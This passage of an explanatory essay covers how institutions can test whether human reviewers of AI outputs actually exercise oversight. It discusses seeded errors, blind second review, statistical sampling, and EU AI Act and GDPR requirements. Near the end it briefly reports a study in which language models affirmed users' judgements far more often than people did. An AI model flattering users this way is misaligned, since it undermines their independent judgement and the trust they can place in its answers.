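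Many organisations have much less than this. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article from a privacy professionals' association, warns that companies tend to offer an organisation chart as proof of oversight. Better evidence would name the reviewer and show what she may decide, when she should step in, whom she then contacts and what happened when the system misbehaved. *LAAF* reviewed 122 studies and found that researchers, too, commonly invoke human oversight without stating who reviews, on what evidence and with what authority to overrule.

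### What a log full of approvals means

Review is ceremonial when a person signs off an output without forming her own judgement, and substantive when she examines the evidence and would reject the output if it were wrong. Either kind of review can produce a log that contains only approvals.

Suppose an AI is wrong 2% of the time, and a careful reviewer rejects 80% of its wrong outputs and none of its correct ones. She overrides 1.6% of outputs on average, so the chance that her log of $n$ outputs contains no overrides is

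$$(1 - 0.016)^n$$

Suppose an AI is wrong 2% of the time and a careful reviewer catches 80% of its errors, while approving all its correct outputs. She has about a 20% chance of approving 100 outputs in a row, so a log of 100 straight approvals is only weak evidence that she is careless. Her chance of approving 1,000 in a row is about one in ten million, and an auditor who sees such a log should assume that something is wrong. But if the AI were wrong only 0.1% of the time, the same reviewer would have a 45% chance of approving 1,000 in a row. Approval logs therefore become less informative about the reviewer as the AI improves.

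Reviewers can also use AI to do their reviews. *AI’s human in the loop means you* (McClune, 2026) cites a news report that several contractors who graded chatbot answers for OpenAI lost their jobs for using AI to do the grading. A log of only their verdicts might have looked normal.

Timing can reveal the worst cases, such as a doctor who approves a two-page letter four seconds after opening it and so hasn't read it. It can't show that a doctor who kept the letter open for four minutes was reading, since she may have been on the phone. A record of whether she opened the blood test that the letter relies on is more informative. Her written reasons help less, since experts often repeat the AI's arguments, as the analysts in the coin-flip trial did. To find out whether a reviewer would catch an error, the institution has to plant errors in some of the work she reviews.

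### Seeded cases

A seeded case is one with a known answer that the institution places among real ones. A hospital could take a correct discharge letter, delete the warning about a dangerous drug interaction, and see whether the reviewer notices. The hospital also needs correct seeded letters to find out how often the reviewer rejects good work. It needs a reliable way to withdraw the faulty letters before they reach a patient.

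Airports have for decades tested baggage screeners with software called threat image projection, which inserts a picture of a gun or bomb into the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. If the screener flags the image, the software reveals that it was a test. If she clears the bag, it shows her what she missed. Screeners therefore get immediate feedback, which most people who review AI do not.

Governments mostly keep the scores secret, but the results of a related American programme leaked in 2015. Undercover testers from the Department of Homeland Security had tried to carry mock weapons and explosives through checkpoints, and screeners missed them in 67 of 70 attempts. The checkpoints' ordinary records could not have revealed this, because they show a missed weapon the same way as a harmless bag. The testers knew the system's weak points, so the figure probably overstates how often ordinary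 smugglers would succeed. But even allowing for luck in only 70 attempts, screeners would be unlikely to catch more than about 12% of such testers in the long run.

Seeded cases have to be rare to give a realistic result. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers searched cluttered images for a target. They missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. A hospital that tests its reviewers on a batch in which half the letters are faulty will probably overestimate how many faults they catch on a normal day.

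Testing is slow when planted faults are rare. If a reviewer reads 100 letters a day and one of them contains a planted fault, she needs eight working weeks to see 40 faults. If she catches 30 of them, her true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 60% to 86%. This range is precise enough to identify a reviewer who catches almost nothing, but not to rank colleagues.

### Blind second review

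A second reviewer can judge real outputs without seeing the AI's score or the first reviewer's verdict. This method avoids inventing faults and can also help estimate how many faults both reviewers missed.

Suppose Anna and Ben review the same letters. Anna finds 40 faulty ones, Ben finds 30, and 24 appear on both lists. Anna found 24 of Ben's 30, so her detection rate is about 80%, and by the same reasoning Ben's is 60%. If Anna's 40 are 80% of all the faulty letters, the total is

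$$N = \frac{40 \times 30}{24} = 50$$

Together they found 46, so about four remain. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate fish populations, and epidemiologists use it to estimate how many cases of a disease are missing from their registers. It assumes that Anna and Ben err independently and that all faults are equally easy to find. If they trained at the same hospital and overlook the same outdated dosing rule, the true number of missed faults will be higher.

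Experience in radiology suggests that blinding matters. RADPEER, a programme that the American College of Radiology launched in 2002, builds peer review into ordinary work. When a radiologist compares a new scan with an older one, she also scores whether she agrees with her colleague's report on the older scan. In the programme's early results, reviewers disagreed with only about 3% of reports. That figure may understate real disagreement, because reviewers can see the original report and may work with its author.

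Radiologists can disagree far more often when they re-read scans without the original report. In a 2010 study by Hani Abujudeh and colleagues, three experienced radiologists re-read 60 CT scans of the abdomen and pelvis this way. Between a quarter and a third of the new readings had major differences from the old ones, even though some of the old readings were their own. Blinding doesn't account for the whole difference, because these scans are harder to read than many of those in RADPEER. Still, a 3% disagreement rate in open peer review doesn't show that a hospital's radiologists are 97% accurate.

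### Re-examining accepted outputs

The remaining test is to draw a random sample of outputs that reviewers accepted and have another expert examine them thoroughly. Suppose she examines 300 and finds no faults. If a share $p$ of all accepted outputs were faulty, the chance of this result would be $(1-p)^{300}$. Setting that equal to 5% gives

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.01$$

The institution can therefore be 95% confident that the fault rate is below about 1% (roughly three divided by the sample size). One fault in the 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

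This assumes that the second expert notices every fault. If she notices only half of them, finding none means that the rate is below about 2%, and if she notices one in five, below about 5%. In 10,000 accepted letters, that raises the limit from 100 faulty ones to 200 or 500. She should therefore review some seeded cases too, to measure how many faults she notices.

A clean sample also does not prove that the original reviewer is any good. If the AI is wrong in only 0.2% of cases, someone who approves everything without reading has a 55% chance of passing this test. The hospital has learned that its letters are mostly sound, which is what patients care about, but only seeded cases would show whether the reviewer would catch the errors if the AI got worse.

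### Should the record name the reviewer?

All these tests produce information about individual employees. In the first version of the AI epidemiology proposal, Tempest-Walters anonymised the overrides, but the published version requires accountable reviewers.

Anonymity makes it safer for a doctor to admit that she overrode the AI because she didn't know how to manage a drug, but it also makes the record much harder to use. Ten overrides by ten doctors are better evidence of a fault in the AI than ten by one doctor who dislikes it, and the hospital can't distinguish these cases if the record is anonymous. The hospital also can't give reviewers feedback or confirm that they were qualified.

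A compromise is to give each reviewer a code and have someone outside her line of management keep the list that links codes to names. Without knowing who reviewer 17 is, analysts could then see that she accepts everything, and the person with the list could identify her if a patient came to harm. The code does little to hide a reviewer's identity in a clinic with one cardiologist. Data protection law also still applies to the record, because the clinic can connect the code to a person.

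The institution also has to decide what it will use the data for. Without some promise to limit its use in discipline, reviewers will have a reason to write what looks good. American aviation separates learning from punishment. Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential reports of mistakes from pilots and others and removed their names, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that people report promptly. A hospital could similarly promise not to use override records for discipline except in cases such as deliberate falsification.

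### Time, authority and penalties

An auditor can check whether a reviewer has enough time to do her job before opening the log. If her workload leaves her one minute per letter and a careful reading takes three, she can read at most a third of the letters properly, however conscientious she is. The auditor should report this as a staffing problem, not as a failure by the reviewer.

The effort it takes to disagree also matters. If approving takes one click and overriding requires a five-minute form, twenty overrides add more than an hour and a half to the reviewer's day. A fairer design would also ask for reasons on a random sample of approvals. In Allegheny County, screeners needed a supervisor's approval to decline to investigate a "mandatory" case, so following the score was easier.

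McClune argues that current systems penalise the person the AI Act expects to override them. She offers little data for this, but regulators have worried about it for years. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019) covers advice from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, that reviewers should have the authority to override the AI and be confident that nobody will penalise them for it. The ICO also wanted organisations to flag reviewers who routinely agree with the AI and can't show that they genuinely assessed its outputs.

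Both halves of that last test are necessary. If an employer treated agreement alone as suspicious, reviewers could protect themselves by rejecting a few good outputs every week.

### What the AI Act will require

The most relevant articles of the AI Act are Article 12 on logs, Article 14 on the design of the AI system, and Article 26 on deployers, the Act's term for organisations that use the system.

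Article 12 is much less demanding than the audit trail above. According to the official text on the European Commission's *Article 12* page, high-risk systems must be able to record events automatically, to help people identify risks and monitor the system's operation. The article specifies what the logs must contain only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising people from camera footage. Those logs must include the times of use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the identity of the people who verified the result, so reviewers of these systems can't be fully anonymous. For a system that scores loan applicants, Article 12 doesn't mention the reviewer, her verdict or her reasons.

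According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the law requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. The design must also help them "remain aware" of automation bias. Awareness is a modest goal, since physicians followed an AI's wrong suggestions even after training.

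The strictest rule concerns remote biometric identification. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. If each would wrongly confirm 20% of false matches and their errors are independent, both would confirm only 4%. But the article doesn't expressly forbid the second person from knowing what the first decided, and that knowledge could remove much of the benefit. The rule also doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers the requirement disproportionate, and these are some of the most likely uses.

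According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, a deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and must monitor the system. If the deployer has reason to think the system presents a risk of the kind the Act defines, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities. A pattern of overrides could be such a reason, so an organisation that records overrides but never reviews them may be taking a legal risk as well as a practical one.

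Deployers must keep automatically generated logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Six months is too short for many audits. A borrower may default on a mortgage years after it was approved, and by then a lender that kept logs only for the minimum period would have none left to check its officers' decisions against.

None of these three articles applies to high-risk systems yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amendment adopted in July, postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. *LAAF* gives the old date for many of the high-risk duties when it states that they have applied since 2 August 2026.

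| High-risk systems | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as many medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Older systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 | 2 August 2030 |

The high-risk rules may never apply to some other older systems. A private lender's credit-scoring system that is in use before December 2027, for example, will be covered only if its design changes significantly after that date. This gives companies a reason to install systems early and change them little. Vendors often update products based on language models, so whether the rules apply to those products will depend largely on what counts as a significant change.

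The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* shows that rules on AI literacy have applied since February 2025. These rules originally required organisations to ensure that staff knew enough about AI, but since the July amendment they require only measures that support staff learning. A company that wants to train its reviewers properly will therefore have to do so mostly on its own initiative.

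### When a person's involvement counts

Some rights under European data protection law already depend on whether a person really took part in a decision. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It exempts decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. When the exemption rests on a contract or consent, people can still ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

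A company can avoid these rules by having a person make the decision. This serves the law's purpose if her review is substantive, but if it is only a formality, applicants get the machine's decision without the protections that apply to automated decisions. The EU's Court of Justice partly closed this gap in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score, even though the lender makes the final choice.

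Article 22 has not changed yet, but the European Commission has proposed restructuring it as part of a wider reform. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights group EDRi, reports that an early compromise text among member states appeared to drop the restructuring. The member states then agreed their position on the reform in October, as the Council of the EU announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026). Three-way negotiations come next, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*.

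Britain has gone further in permitting automated decisions. Freshfields' *UK data reforms unpacked* explains that the old Article 22 largely prohibited significant decisions without meaningful human involvement. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, whose new rules took full effect on 5 February 2026, generally allows such decisions with safeguards. The organisation must tell people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

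A British lender could let software reject a mortgage applicant on financial data alone, if it offered the safeguards. Rules remain stricter for sensitive information, including health data, so a clinic could let software alone decide whether the man with back pain sees a surgeon only if he gave explicit consent or the clinic met a narrow legal condition.

The British Act defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* explains that the person needs real influence over the decision before it takes effect, and the authority, discretion and competence to change it, so a "rubber stamp" isn't enough. This distinction is close to the one between substantive and ceremonial review. Ministers can, however, make regulations about what counts as meaningful. The ICO (2026) consulted on more detailed guidance between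 March and May.

The same Act has a much weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives no human being an opportunity to accept, reject or influence them. Having an officer who could object but never looks at the decisions would apparently satisfy the test.

### Do oversight rules legitimise bad systems?

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, thinks rules like these can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies and argued that people mostly can't do what the policies expect. The rules then make faulty or controversial algorithms look safe, so governments adopt them more readily. When something goes wrong, the blame falls on the front-line official who failed to intervene rather than the agency that bought the system or the company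 that sold it.

Green wants to move the burden from individual reviewers to institutions. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to show that the algorithm is appropriate for the decision and give evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public or its representatives would then have to review and approve this justification before the agency could go ahead. If experiments showed that officials couldn't catch the algorithm's errors, the agency couldn't cite their presence as a reason to use the algorithm.

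The evidence on reviewers partly supports him. Most of the bail judges did worse than their algorithm, but the child-welfare screeners in Allegheny County often resisted wrong scores, so people can provide useful oversight when they have independent information. His political claim is harder to test, because that requires knowing whether governments would have rejected these algorithms without the promise of a human reviewer.

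Defenders of the AI Act can reply that it doesn't rely on oversight alone. Article 14 describes human oversight as a way to reduce risks, in particular those that remain after the Act's other requirements are applied. Public authorities must also check that a high-risk system is in the EU's database before using it. This makes the system more visible, but it is much weaker than the public approval Green proposes. The Act also doesn't require each deployer to carry out the tests of reviewers that Green proposes.

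Another reply is to keep human oversight but stop trusting it by default. Johann Laux, a legal scholar at Oxford, argued in 2023 for "institutionalised distrust", which would require overseers to justify their decisions, serve for limited periods and often decide collectively. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) considers how regulators could check whether oversight works, from simple checklists to costly experiments. A checklist could confirm that a reviewer exists and has an override button, but this would give the false comfort that Green fears. An experiment could show whether the reviewer uses the button when she should, but a small clinic couldn't afford one for every system. Regulators could ask vendors to run the experiments and leave clinics to do the cheaper seeded tests.

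Green's remedy could also become a formality. Officials could approve a thick file of evidence without reading it carefully, just as a tired doctor might approve a letter, and a slow process would delay good systems along with bad ones. His case for requiring evidence before deployment seems stronger than his case for a public vote on each system, at least for routine tools. The case for public approval is much stronger for an algorithm that helps decide who goes to jail.

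Banks (2026) argues in *Humans-around-the-loop* that the quality of oversight depends on how the professionals who use a system relate to one another, to its developers, and to the people their decisions affect. A doctor learns what good judgement looks like partly by arguing with other doctors. If an AI gives her a confident answer, she may stop asking them. Banks cites a study in which leading language models affirmed users' judgements 49% more often than people did, and users preferred the models that agreed with them.

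Her essay makes an argument without testing it, and the study doesn't show that doctors who use AI consult their colleagues less. But the Mayo Clinic's experience with alerts fits her view. A panel of specialists had to talk to one another to work out why the alerts misfired, and developers who never meet the doctors would have had only the override rates.

Her view conflicts somewhat with blind review, which works by keeping people apart. A hospital can have both if its reviewers record their verdicts separately and then discuss them. It should also hear from patients, who appear in most audit trails only as cases. The man with back pain may be the only person who knows that his foot has gone numb since the appointment, and no test of the doctor's reviewing would reveal that unless someone asked the patient.
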